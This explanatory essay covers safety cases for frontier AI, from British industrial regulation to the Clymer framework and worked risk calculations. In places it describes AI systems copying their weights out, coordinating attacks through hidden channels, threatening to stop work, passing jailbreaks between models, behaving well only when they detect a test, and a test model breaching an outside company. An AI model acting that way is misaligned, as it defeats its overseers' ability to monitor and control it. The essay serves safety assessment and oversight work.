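# Safety cases for advanced AI: the claim, the deployment window and the catastrophe threshold

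## What a safety case is

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can safely use a particular system for a particular purpose. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, usually before a decision where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as starting up a reactor or putting an aircraft into service. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the case, and a board of directors or a regulator decides whether to go ahead. British regulators have worked with safety cases for decades in nuclear power, offshore oil, railways and defence. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have been adapting the method to the most capable AI models, where the concern is a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage.

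### The four components

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They take the underlying definition from Britain's Ministry of Defence, and the parts are easier to see in an older industry than in AI. Suppose a factory keeps liquid chlorine, which turns into a poisonous gas when it escapes, in one large tank near a town. (The plant and its figures are imaginary.)

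The objective is the result that counts as safe enough. For the tank, it might be keeping the chance of a release that kills someone outside the fence below ten in a million per year. An objective has to concern outcomes, because claims about the product ("the tank meets the engineering code") or the process ("we tested the valves by the best available method") could be true of a tank that later poisons the town.

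The argument is the reasoning for why the objective is met. Say the company's engineers find three ways for a deadly amount of chlorine to get out: pressure bursts the tank, corrosion eats through the wall, or a hose comes loose while a tanker is unloading. They put the yearly chances at no more than two, three and four in a million. The chance that at least one happens in a year is at most their sum, nine in a million, whether or not the failures are independent. So the tank meets its objective, provided the engineers haven't missed another failure likely enough to push the total above it.

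The evidence for the three estimates includes test records for the relief valves, measurements of the tank wall, trials of the valve that closes when a hose parts, and failure data from similar plants. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds: this tank, at most fifty tonnes of chlorine, trained staff at the hose, and the next five years. If the company reroutes the pipework in the third year, the old case no longer covers the plant. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), by an official who worked on offshore safety in Australia, traces the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England, which killed 28 people on the site, to a poorly executed plant modification.

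### How a claim breaks down into evidence

The top-level claim in a safety case is nearly always too broad to test directly; nobody can run the chlorine plant for a million years and count the deaths. The author therefore splits the claim into narrower ones, and splits those again, until evidence can settle each one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, gives the example of a claim that reactor fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Calculations, experiments and operating experience can all help test that claim. The regulator expects several kinds of evidence to support an important claim.

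Goal structuring notation, which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, is a way to draw the result. Claims go in rectangles, the reasoning that links a claim to its subclaims goes in parallelograms, and references to evidence go in circles. Ovals marked with an A hold assumptions. Laid out as a nested list, the chlorine case looks like this:

- Claim (rectangle): the yearly chance of a fatal release beyond the fence is below ten in a million.
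  - Context: one tank, at most fifty tonnes, five years.
  - Reasoning (parallelogram): take each way that chlorine could escape, limit its chance, and add up the limits.
    - Assumption (oval): the engineers have found every credible way.
    - Claim: a burst has a chance of at most two in a million. Evidence (circle): relief valve tests.
    - Claim: corrosion has a chance of at most three in a million. Evidence: wall measurements.
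    - Claim: a loose hose has a chance of at most four in a million. Evidence: trials of the shut-off valve.

Every line in such a diagram is an assertion. Under the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), joining two subclaims to a claim means that if the subclaims are true, the claim is too. A critic can therefore accept all three estimates for the tank and still reject the conclusion by pointing to an escape route that the engineers missed. The assumption about completeness has nothing underneath it because, in this notation, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. It applies to the whole branch below. Authors can also mark a claim with a hollow diamond to show that they have not yet argued for it. No claim may support itself, directly or indirectly.

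The notation is widely used. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this form. But the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group accepts that using the notation does nothing to establish that a case is true. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who investigated the loss of a British military aircraft, describes diagrams several yards long in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* and warns of "a false comfort in complexity".

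### Who has to prove what

The reviewer of a safety case starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue against it. This presumption matters most when nobody knows the answer. If no one has measured the wall of the chlorine tank, a regulator who requires proof of safety can withhold permission, while one who must prove danger before acting has no evidence to act on. Wilkinson lists this power to prohibit an activity among the common features of British safety case regimes, along with a regulator competent enough to challenge the operator's analysis.

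The presumption also creates a bad incentive, since an author who needs a system approved will tend to look for reasons to approve it. The field offers two partial remedies. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends that people argue against a case while writing and reviewing it, and in 2021 it added symbols for counter-arguments to the notation. The other remedy comes from Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion. He held that a safety case's main purpose is to assure the operators themselves that they have been systematic, and that satisfying the regulator comes second. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of practice in six British industries, reports this view.

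A safety case includes an argument as well as evidence, so a test report alone is not one. If a developer reports that an AI model failed a set of hacking tasks, someone still has to explain why the tasks were hard enough, why the model could not have done better with more help, and why the result will hold once millions of people are using the model. A clean accident record also needs an argument, because good results can come about "by design or by luck", as HSJ, a British magazine for health service managers, put it.

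A checklist shows that the developer took certain steps but contains no argument that they are enough. In AI, a safety case is most likely to be confused with a company's safety framework, its general policy for managing the risks of all its advanced models. Such policies usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. A safety case concerns one particular system. It can borrow the framework's thresholds, but Buhl and colleagues insist that it must also justify them by showing why a model below the threshold poses an acceptable risk. A capability threshold is not a probability of harm, so something has to connect the two.

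### Rules, goals and the British history

Safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals rather than specific rules. Wilkinson gives a British example of each style. The Power Press Regulations of 1965 barred anyone from using a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 set a goal, "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the factory owner to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

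Which style works better seems to depend on the technology. Many people credited the press regulations with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubts that they would have worked as well without active inspectors. Specific rules seem well suited to a common machine that fails in familiar ways. They suit a one-off plant or a fast-moving technology less well, because a company can obey every rule without understanding its own risks, and because the rules may delay better methods. Sujan and colleagues report both complaints. Under a goal, the company chooses its method and uses the safety case to show that the method reaches the goal.

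The two styles also mix in practice. Wilkinson explains that once a British regulator accepts a safety case, running the plant in any other way becomes an offence, so the operator has in effect written rules for itself. The usual goal in Britain is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The phrase leaves companies room for judgement, and some struggled to know when they had done enough.

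The British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* allowed only corporate bodies to hold a site licence and barred them from transferring it. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to that year. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* describe Condition 23 of today's standard licence, which requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case and to identify the limits within which it must run the site.

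Accidents then helped spread the method to other industries. After the Flixborough disaster, a British expert committee proposed that companies identify major hazards, control them, and plan for those controls failing. A release of poisonous chemicals at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a similar European directive, and from 1984 British manufacturers with dangerous substances on site had to write a safety report. The Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 men in 1988, led to safety cases in offshore oil and gas. Defence followed in the mid-1990s. But Wilkinson traces the central principle, that whoever creates a risk must control it, to a planned review of workplace safety that reported in 1972, before any of these three disasters.

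It is hard to say whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence, but note that most practitioners believe in them. There are some good anecdotes, such as Wilkinson's account of an oil platform from the 1970s. While preparing its safety case, the operator discovered that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. This suggests that writing a safety case can reveal real dangers before a regulator reads it, but it doesn't show how often this happens, or how often the work produces only paperwork.

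### Why the idea appealed to people working on AI

By early 2024 many researchers were asking AI companies to show that their systems were safe, but few had spelled out what that would involve. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) quote one proposal that the evidence be "informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability", and a Californian bill that called for a "positive safety determination". They found such requirements nebulous and proposed safety cases to make them concrete. Buhl and colleagues added that specific rules are hard to write for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) because the technology is new and changes quickly, and most of the expertise is in the companies. The British government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety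 frameworks.

Specialists from the older field have been less impressed. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers adopted the name without much of the practice. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that passing tests without a crash is only one part of the case. Most AI proposals concentrate on the moment of release. This criticism seems fair for a case that rests on testing alone, but less damaging to the general method, which could also cover decisions about training.

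The assumption that the engineers had found every way the chlorine could escape looks like a bigger difficulty. Chlorine can leave a tank in a limited number of ways, all of which chemists understand. A general-purpose AI model can do an enormous variety of things for many different users, so a list of its possible routes to catastrophe is much harder to complete. The evidence also differs in kind. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts it into types that include behavioural tests, expert judgement, records from real use, and mechanistic evidence about why a model behaves as it does. The works it lists rely on behavioural tests far more often than on mechanistic evidence, roughly the reverse of what an engineer would want for a tank wall.

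Because the word "safe" can cover so much, five questions help to pin down what a given case commits its author to.

- What does the case claim? "No one will steal the model" and "no one will die because of the model" need quite different arguments.
- About what system? A model on its own may be less safe than the same model with monitoring software and human reviewers around it, a combination that Clymer and colleagues call an AI macrosystem.
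- For how long? The Office for Nuclear Regulation expect a nuclear case to state the period for which it is valid. The AI equivalent is the deployment window.
- Against what limit? A claim of low risk is hard to check until someone says how low, and the limit means little without a period attached, since a one in a thousand chance per week is very different from the same chance per year.
- Who decides? The same document could go to the developer's own managers, to an outside auditor or to a regulator who can refuse permission.

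## The 2024 proposal that defined the terms for AI

In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues described what a developer would have to argue before deploying a powerful AI system, and named the parts of that argument. Many people who work on AI safety now use those names. Feakins and colleagues think the proposal strays too far from older safety engineering, but they note that major international reports draw on it to define safety cases, and that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute built templates directly on its arguments.

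Combined, the definitions give the claim that if a developer deploys a given macrosystem in a given setting for a given window, the estimated probability that its AI systems cause a catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. Clymer and colleagues use the term "evaluator" for whoever judges the claim, such as a regulator or an industry committee.

### The parts of the claim

A macrosystem is a collection of advanced AI models, other software and people. Clymer and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's millions of GPT-4 instances (running copies of the model), the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for changing the scope of the deployment, such as by cutting off some users or features.

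The macrosystem includes people because they affect the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose someone asks GPT-4 for help in making a nerve agent. A filter flags the answer, a contractor reads it and closes the account, and if other people have used the same method, OpenAI withdraws the feature that made it possible. A case about the model alone would leave out all three safeguards and the ways they can fail. If the company halves the number of reviewers, the macrosystem changes even though the model stays the same, and the developer needs a new argument. So the evidence has to cover details such as how many flagged outputs a reviewer reads in an hour and how many dangerous ones the reviewer misses.

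The deployment setting is whatever the macrosystem interacts with, including users, online services and physical infrastructure. A deployment can be private, such as using a powerful model inside the company to automate AI research or testing it in a less secure environment than before.

The deployment window is the period for which the macrosystem operates in that setting. Extending it requires a new assessment. Deployment may also end before the window does, because Clymer and colleagues want auditors to watch the system throughout and revoke its certificate if new evidence undermines the case. Users may find new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions), and some models may go on learning. Clymer and colleagues don't suggest a length for the window, but a later proposal with the same lead author offers one way to choose it. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against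 Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) have the developer forecast the risk one month ahead, assuming the company can notice and fix a growing problem within that time. They call the month arbitrary, but it seems sound that a forecast should cover at least the time the developer needs to react.

The developer must fix in advance how severe an outcome has to be to count as a catastrophe, ideally with lower probability thresholds for worse outcomes. Lesser harms, including harmful bias, fall outside the claim. Feakins and colleagues question this cut-off. Since engineers already regard a system that pursues the wrong goal as a hazard, Feakins and colleagues ask whether it counts as one here only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. The objection has some force, because the same fault can cause both small and large accidents, and the small ones are often the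 best warning. But a probability estimate needs a clearly defined outcome. A developer could keep the cut-off for the main claim and still use minor accidents as evidence.

The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, and it isn't tied to a time period. A developer who accepted a 0.1% risk in each of twelve one-month deployment windows would accept a risk of about 1.2% over a year.

### Where the macrosystem ends

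The definition of causing a catastrophe covers AI systems that are "part of or originate from the AI macrosystem". The words "originate from" extend the claim well beyond the developer's own servers, though it isn't always clear how far.

A bank might pay to fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it further on the bank's own examples. The copy originates from the macrosystem, so the developer is responsible for it. Clymer and colleagues account for customers by making assumptions about the setting, such as "companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service". But a customer can follow the terms and still create a problem. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can erode a model's safeguards. Tests of the original model therefore provide little evidence about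 the bank's copy. The developer would need to test the copies too, or restrict what customers can train them to do.

When the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, the software that the developer wraps around it belongs to the macrosystem, and the websites and outside services it uses belong to the setting. A capable agent can extend its own setting. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model under internal test had breached Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A safety case for those tests that listed only the intended test environment would have described the wrong setting. The developer therefore needs evidence for where the setting ends, just as it needs evidence for its claims about the model.

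If a thief steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model, the thief's copies also originate from the macrosystem, but they run without its filters and reviewers. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the developer to rule out the theft itself. This seems the right choice, because the window otherwise creates a loophole. If someone steals the weights in the second month of a three-month window and uses them in an attack two years later, the claim that no catastrophe occurs during the window is still true.

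Distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, is harder to classify. US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of using it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation copies no weights, but the new model gets some of its abilities from the old one. It is unclear whether the new model "originates from" the macrosystem, and an evaluator would have to settle this before approving a case.

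### Open weights and the endless window

A deployment window cannot be enforced for an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anybody can download. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model, and an evaluator can refuse to renew its approval, but neither can recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month from one website. Even if OpenAI released a safer version, people could keep using the old one.

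If the deployment window has no end date, the developer has to limit the total risk over all future years. If the chance of a catastrophe stayed at 0.1% a year, the total would reach about 1% after ten years and keep rising towards 100%. If it began at 0.1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 0.2%. The argument therefore depends on how quickly the risk falls. It might fall because defenders improve and attackers move on to newer models. It might also grow for a while, as people find better ways to fine-tune the old model or build more effective software around it. Clymer and colleagues recommend watching for such improvements and withdrawing a model that becomes dangerous, but they note that this works only if the weights are secure.

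Most of the macrosystem also disappears when a developer releases the weights. The developer can publish a filter alongside them, but users can switch it off, and no reviewer sees what they do with the model. Two of the four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues propose, control and trustworthiness, assume that the weights are secure. In practice the developer would have to show that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, with a wide enough margin to allow for later improvements. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues mention that open models might instead make society resilient enough to offset their own danger, but they don't develop the idea.

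Tse and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, accept that the tests that trigger precautions before release should have more conservative limits for open models than for closed ones. They also caution against exaggerating the danger, because the largest models need expensive computers and technical skill to run and modify, which limits the most serious misuse to attackers with considerable resources. Open weights let outside researchers find flaws and let defenders adapt models to their own systems. These are good reasons to publish some models, but an open release still has no end date.

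### What counts as causing a catastrophe

Under the proposal, a macrosystem causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe happens and "would have been unlikely to occur without the direct involvement" of its AI systems. The harm may come from a person misusing a model, from a model acting alone, or from the two together, but the test has problems with cases of misuse.

In August 2026 American agencies warned that hackers were targeting Siemens industrial controllers, small computers that run equipment such as water pumps. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the hackers used AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools and also exploited known flaws. The agencies warned of disruption, damaged equipment and safety incidents. If a future campaign of this kind poisoned a city's water and killed two thousand people, would the model that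 wrote the scripts have caused the catastrophe?

If the attackers would have had a 10% chance of success without the model, most people would call that unlikely, so the model counts as a cause. If they would have had a 60% chance, the model does not count as a cause, even if its help raised their chance to 95%. Clymer and colleagues don't say where between these two figures the cutoff falls. Wherever it falls, the test treats a matter of degree as yes or no, so a model could make many likely attacks considerably more likely and never count as a cause of any of them.

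The word "direct" is vague too. Writing the attack script is surely direct involvement, translating the controller's manual might be, and teaching one of the hackers to program the year before probably isn't. The involvement is clearly direct in the attack Otto (2026) describes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, because the AI system carried out the attack itself.

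Rival models create a more serious gap. If the attackers could have used another company's model that was just as good, the catastrophe would have been likely without the first company's model, so under a literal reading of the test, that model didn't cause it. The same reasoning applies to the other company's model, so with several similar models on the market, every developer could truthfully deny causing a catastrophe that their products together had made possible. A regulator could instead compare the outcome with a world that had no such models, but each developer would then be held responsible for what its competitors sell.

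Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of added risk. The developer estimates the risk with its AI assistant and safeguards in place, then subtracts the estimated risk in a world without the assistant. The rise from 60% to 95% would then count as 35 percentage points of added risk. This is a clear improvement, because partial contributions count and nobody needs to define "unlikely". The method still doesn't deal well with rival companies, because a world without one company's assistant may contain another's. It also depends on an estimate of how successful attackers would be without the assistant, which the developer must base partly on a survey of experts.

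### Six steps for a thousand trial users

To turn the claim into a full safety case, Clymer and colleagues propose six steps modelled on failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that examines how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. One of their examples is a developer who wants to give 1,000 trial users access to a macrosystem through a chat console. Suppose that the trial lasts three months and that each user gets an assistant that can search the web and run code. (These details are imaginary.)

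The developer first defines the macrosystem and the deployment decision. The macrosystem includes the model, possibly including how the developer trained it, the watchdog models that check its outputs, the human reviewers and the rules for stopping the trial. The decision is to give 1,000 people access for three months. If the developer later wants to let the assistants send email, that is a separate decision that needs its own argument.

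The developer next replaces "no catastrophe" with a list of specific unacceptable outcomes. For the trial, the list might include the assistants helping someone build a biological weapon, or the weights leaving the company's servers. The developer then breaks these outcomes down further. For example, the weights will stay on the servers only if outsiders can't steal them unaided and the AI systems neither copy themselves out nor help a thief. The rest of the case argues only against the outcomes on the list, so it assumes the list is complete, just as the chlorine tank example assumed that the engineers had thought of every way for the gas to escape.

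In step three, the developer justifies its assumptions about the setting, meaning the claims that don't depend on how the AI behaves. It might have to show that the 1,000 accounts belong to the people it invited, that those people can't resell access, and that human hackers can't reach the weights. Outside auditors could check the security of the weights by trying to break in.

The developer then divides the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to study. In the trial, the obvious subsystem is one user's assistant and its watchdogs, which gives 1,000 nearly identical units. This division is necessary in practice because a team can retrain one assistant to misbehave and see whether the watchdogs stop it, but can hardly train 1,000 assistants to seize control of a mock company together.

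In step five, the developer estimates how likely it is that at least one subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome without meaningful help from the others. The 1,000 assistants are not 1,000 independent chances of disaster, because the developer can learn from failed attempts. If a watchdog catches one assistant trying to copy its weights, the developer could shut down all 1,000 until the evaluator approves a new case. Under that policy, a catastrophe requires an attempt to succeed before the developer catches any attempt, and Clymer and colleagues give formulas for estimating the chance of this. The benefit depends on the developer keeping its commitment to shut the assistants down. If managers dismissed the first incident as a glitch, the system would be riskier than the one the evaluator approved.

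Finally, the developer considers what the subsystems might do together. Clymer and colleagues describe three dangers:

- Many AI systems could attack at once and overwhelm the developer before it can respond.
- Systems that run hospitals or power grids could threaten to stop work.
- A large group could pool its knowledge and do something that no single system could manage, such as designing a biological weapon.

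The threat to stop work hardly applies to a three-month trial, since nobody's power supply depends on it. The other two depend mainly on whether the assistants can communicate, so the developer would look for hidden channels, such as web pages where one assistant could leave messages for others. It could also measure how research quality changes when 10, 100 or 1,000 assistants work together. A jailbreak might also spread through such channels. Clymer and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got models to try to pass a jailbreak on to other models.

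A successful trial would give the developer some evidence that a larger release is safe, but only from certain failures. If single assistants occasionally misbehave for unrelated reasons, a trial with 1,000 users will probably reveal it, and the developer can see whether the rate rises as it admits more people. Coordinated misbehaviour could come without warning, because assistants that were waiting for a good opportunity would behave well throughout the trial.

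### Four kinds of argument, and the models of 2026

Steps five and six set out which risks to assess, but the developer still needs reasons to think those risks are low. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible reasons into four kinds and illustrate them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

- Inability: the AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. The robber is an infant.
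- Control: the AI systems might be capable of causing one, but monitoring, isolation or other measures would stop them. The robber is in jail.
- Trustworthiness: the AI systems could cause one but won't, because they reliably behave as intended. The robber doesn't steal.
- Deference: AI advisers that are at least as reliable as human decision-makers judge the AI systems to be safe. The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond.

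They expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models became more powerful. They rated sixteen examples on how soon a developer could use each one, how much confidence it could give and how well it would work for very powerful systems. None received top marks on all three. Google DeepMind adopted the inability and control categories for its planned safety cases about misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

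The inability argument has weakened the most as AI has progressed. To make it, a developer usually has a red team, a group of people playing the attackers, devise safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, then shows that the model fails them even after fine-tuning. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues wrote that existing systems seemed "utterly incapable" of achieving unacceptable outcomes. In 2025, though, several companies added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model. Because the developer has to prove safety, that admission defeated an inability argument about hacking. A few weeks later the company released the model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety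 overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, the model can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and find ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Developers can still make the inability argument in some cases. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. That uncertainty may be hard to reduce, because a convincing inability argument needs tests difficult enough to show how far the model falls short. Anthropic said of another model that the company's most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in ability, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Losing this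 argument matters most for developers of open-weight models, who have few others to use.

Developers of closed models can fall back on control, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful hacking when it released Astra. But the skills that defeat an inability argument also make control harder. A model that can break into well-protected systems may be able to break out of its own restrictions, and the Hugging Face breach makes it unwise to assume that a test environment will contain a model. Developers can no longer base control on the model being a poor hacker, but control can still work if they measure how often a model that is trying its hardest gets past the safeguards.

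Trustworthiness has also become harder to establish because the argument for it depends on reliable tests of behaviour, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only when tested. One of the sixteen examples from 2024 was the argument that a model could not be hiding bad intentions because it lacked the awareness to know when to hide them. Few developers could confidently argue this about a model that recognises its own tests.

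The deference argument requires AI advisers to be both competent and trustworthy. More capable models should be more competent advisers, but a developer would have to demonstrate their trustworthiness through the same behavioural tests that models are learning to recognise.

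## A worked calculation of risk over a deployment window

Suppose a developer wants to run one million copies of an AI assistant for three months, and an evaluator will accept at most a 0.1% chance that the deployment causes a catastrophe. These figures are illustrative, and how to set an acceptable limit is a separate question. Each copy, together with the software that monitors it, is one subsystem. To keep the arithmetic short, the calculation covers only the risk that an assistant attempts to cause a catastrophe without a malicious user directing it.

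### One million copies at one in a billion

The simplest model gives every subsystem the same chance p of causing a catastrophe during the window, and treats the n subsystems as independent, like separate rolls of a die. One subsystem stays safe with probability 1 − p, and all of them stay safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

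With p at one in a billion and n at one million, this comes to just under 0.1%, so the deployment barely passes. For risks this small, the answer is very close to n × p, so a developer who doubles the number of copies has to halve the risk from each.

In practice, the chances are unlikely to be equal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assign each query its own probability of producing a dangerous answer, then multiply the chances that each answer is safe to get the chance that all of them are. They find that a few queries often account for much of the risk. The same total of 0.1% could come from 999,999 harmless copies and one copy with a 0.1% chance of disaster. A developer who tested a random thousand copies would almost certainly miss the dangerous one.

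Clymer and colleagues call the equal-and-independent model naive. One obvious problem is that the copies share weights, so they all have the same flaws. But if each copy's chance of failure, averaged over everything the developer doesn't know, really is one in a billion, the total risk cannot exceed 0.1%, however closely the copies are linked. Such links lower the total risk because they make failures cluster.

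But the developer rarely knows that average. Suppose the estimate of one in a billion is right if the model has no hidden flaw, but there is a 1% chance of a shared flaw that raises every copy's risk to one in a million. If the flaw exists, the chance that at least one of the million copies causes a catastrophe is about 63%. The overall risk is then about 0.7%, seven times the limit. A few thousand tests could not distinguish a one-in-a-million risk per copy from a one-in-a-billion risk.

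Shared flaws are more dangerous among safeguards, where safety depends on at least one working. Suppose three monitoring models check every action and each misses 1% of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss one dangerous action in a million, but if they all miss the same ones, that rises to one in a hundred.

Real models seem to fall in between. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so better monitors may also be less independent. Neither experiment involved a model trying to get past its monitors, so the size of the effect in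 that setting is unclear.

### One success before one catch

Independence also fails because the developer can shut down every copy after catching one in a serious attempt. Under that policy, Clymer and colleagues split the risk into two factors:

- the chance that there is at least one competent attempt during the window
- the chance, if there is, that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one

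Each attempt succeeds, gets caught or fails unnoticed. An unnoticed failure settles nothing, since another attempt may follow, so the second factor depends only on the other two outcomes:

P(succeeds) / (P(succeeds) + P(caught))

Suppose the developer puts the chance of any serious attempt at 2%. In staged exercises, 1% of attempts succeed, the developer catches 19%, and the remaining 80% fail unnoticed. The chance that an attempt succeeds before one is caught is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.19), or 5%. Multiplying by 2% gives 0.1%, which is exactly the limit.

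The formula can overstate the risk because it assumes that attempts continue until one succeeds or the developer catches one. With only one attempt, the risk would be 0.02%. The formula can also understate the risk. For example, an AI system whose attempt fails unnoticed may learn something about the safeguards. If practice raised the success rate to 4% and cut the catch rate to 16%, the overall risk would be 0.4%. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the AI systems a generous number of failed practice attempts before measuring their success rate.

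The formula also depends on attempts happening one at a time. If a hundred copies acted at the same moment, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 63%, and shutting them down afterwards would be too late.

### Claims joined by "and" and "or"

This 0.1% covers one of three routes to catastrophe. The full claim is that no assistant succeeds in an attempt of its own, no user causes a catastrophe with an assistant's help, and nobody steals the weights. If each route carried a 0.1% risk, the total would be about 0.3%, so the developer has to divide the limit among the routes.

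Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, take two rules for "and" from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. The product rule multiplies the probabilities that the claims are true. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts about each claim and subtracts the total from one. Claims joined by "or" work differently, because the conclusion survives if any one of them is true. For two claims with probabilities a and b:

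| Conclusion needs | If the claims are independent | However they are linked | Example with 95% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| both claims ("and") | a × b | at least a + b − 1 | 90.25%, or at least 90% |
| either claim ("or") | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | at least the larger of a and b | 99.75%, or at least 95% |

Barrett and colleagues say the sum-of-doubts rule assumes independence, but the lower bound holds without that assumption. The rule is therefore better when nobody knows how the claims are linked, and it is only slightly more pessimistic when the doubts are small. The links matter much more when claims are joined by "or". A second argument for the same conclusion can cut the doubt from 5% to 0.25% if the two arguments are independent, but it can add nothing if they always fail together.

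When a conclusion depends on several claims all being true, each claim needs high confidence. Barrett and colleagues worked through one fragment of a safety case about hacking, which concludes that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rests on three claims: detection within one day, a revised safety case within five more days, and shutdown within one more. Counting the assumptions that connect these claims to their evidence and to the conclusion, the fragment has seven components. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each component needs about 99.3%. When they tried lower figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three claims, the product rule gave 20% confidence in the conclusion. The sum of doubts exceeded one, so that method guaranteed no confidence.

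Under these rules, every extra claim that is less than certain lowers the score, so an author who writes down an assumption gets a lower score than one who leaves it out. Assurance 2.0 lets the assessor adjust the numbers by hand to compensate, but then the result depends on the assessor's judgement again.

### What the window does to the limit

Suppose the evaluator renews the deployment every three months, each time accepting a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over k windows is 1 − 0.999ᵏ, which is about 0.4% after one year and 3.9% after ten. If five developers run similar deployments for ten years, the evaluator will have approved 200 safety cases, and the chance of at least one catastrophe will be about 18%.

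The windows are probably not independent, since the same hidden flaw could persist from one to the next. As with the copies, dependence can lower the total risk for a given average risk, but it can't raise the total above the simple sum, which is 20% for the five developers.

A limit per window also gives developers an incentive to choose short windows. A deployment with a 0.3% risk over three months fails a 0.1% limit. If the developer applies for three separate one-month windows, each has a risk of about 0.1% and passes, although the deployment is the same. With one-day windows, a developer could pass every assessment with a daily risk of 0.1%, which adds up to a risk of about 31% over a year.

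The evaluator can close this loophole by fixing the limit per unit of time. If the limit is L per year, a window lasting a fraction w of a year has a limit of 1 − (1 − L)ʷ, which is nearly L × w when L is small. A yearly limit of 0.1% allows about 0.025% for three months and 0.008% for one month. Short windows still help because the developer has to re-examine the evidence sooner, but they no longer make the limit easier to meet.

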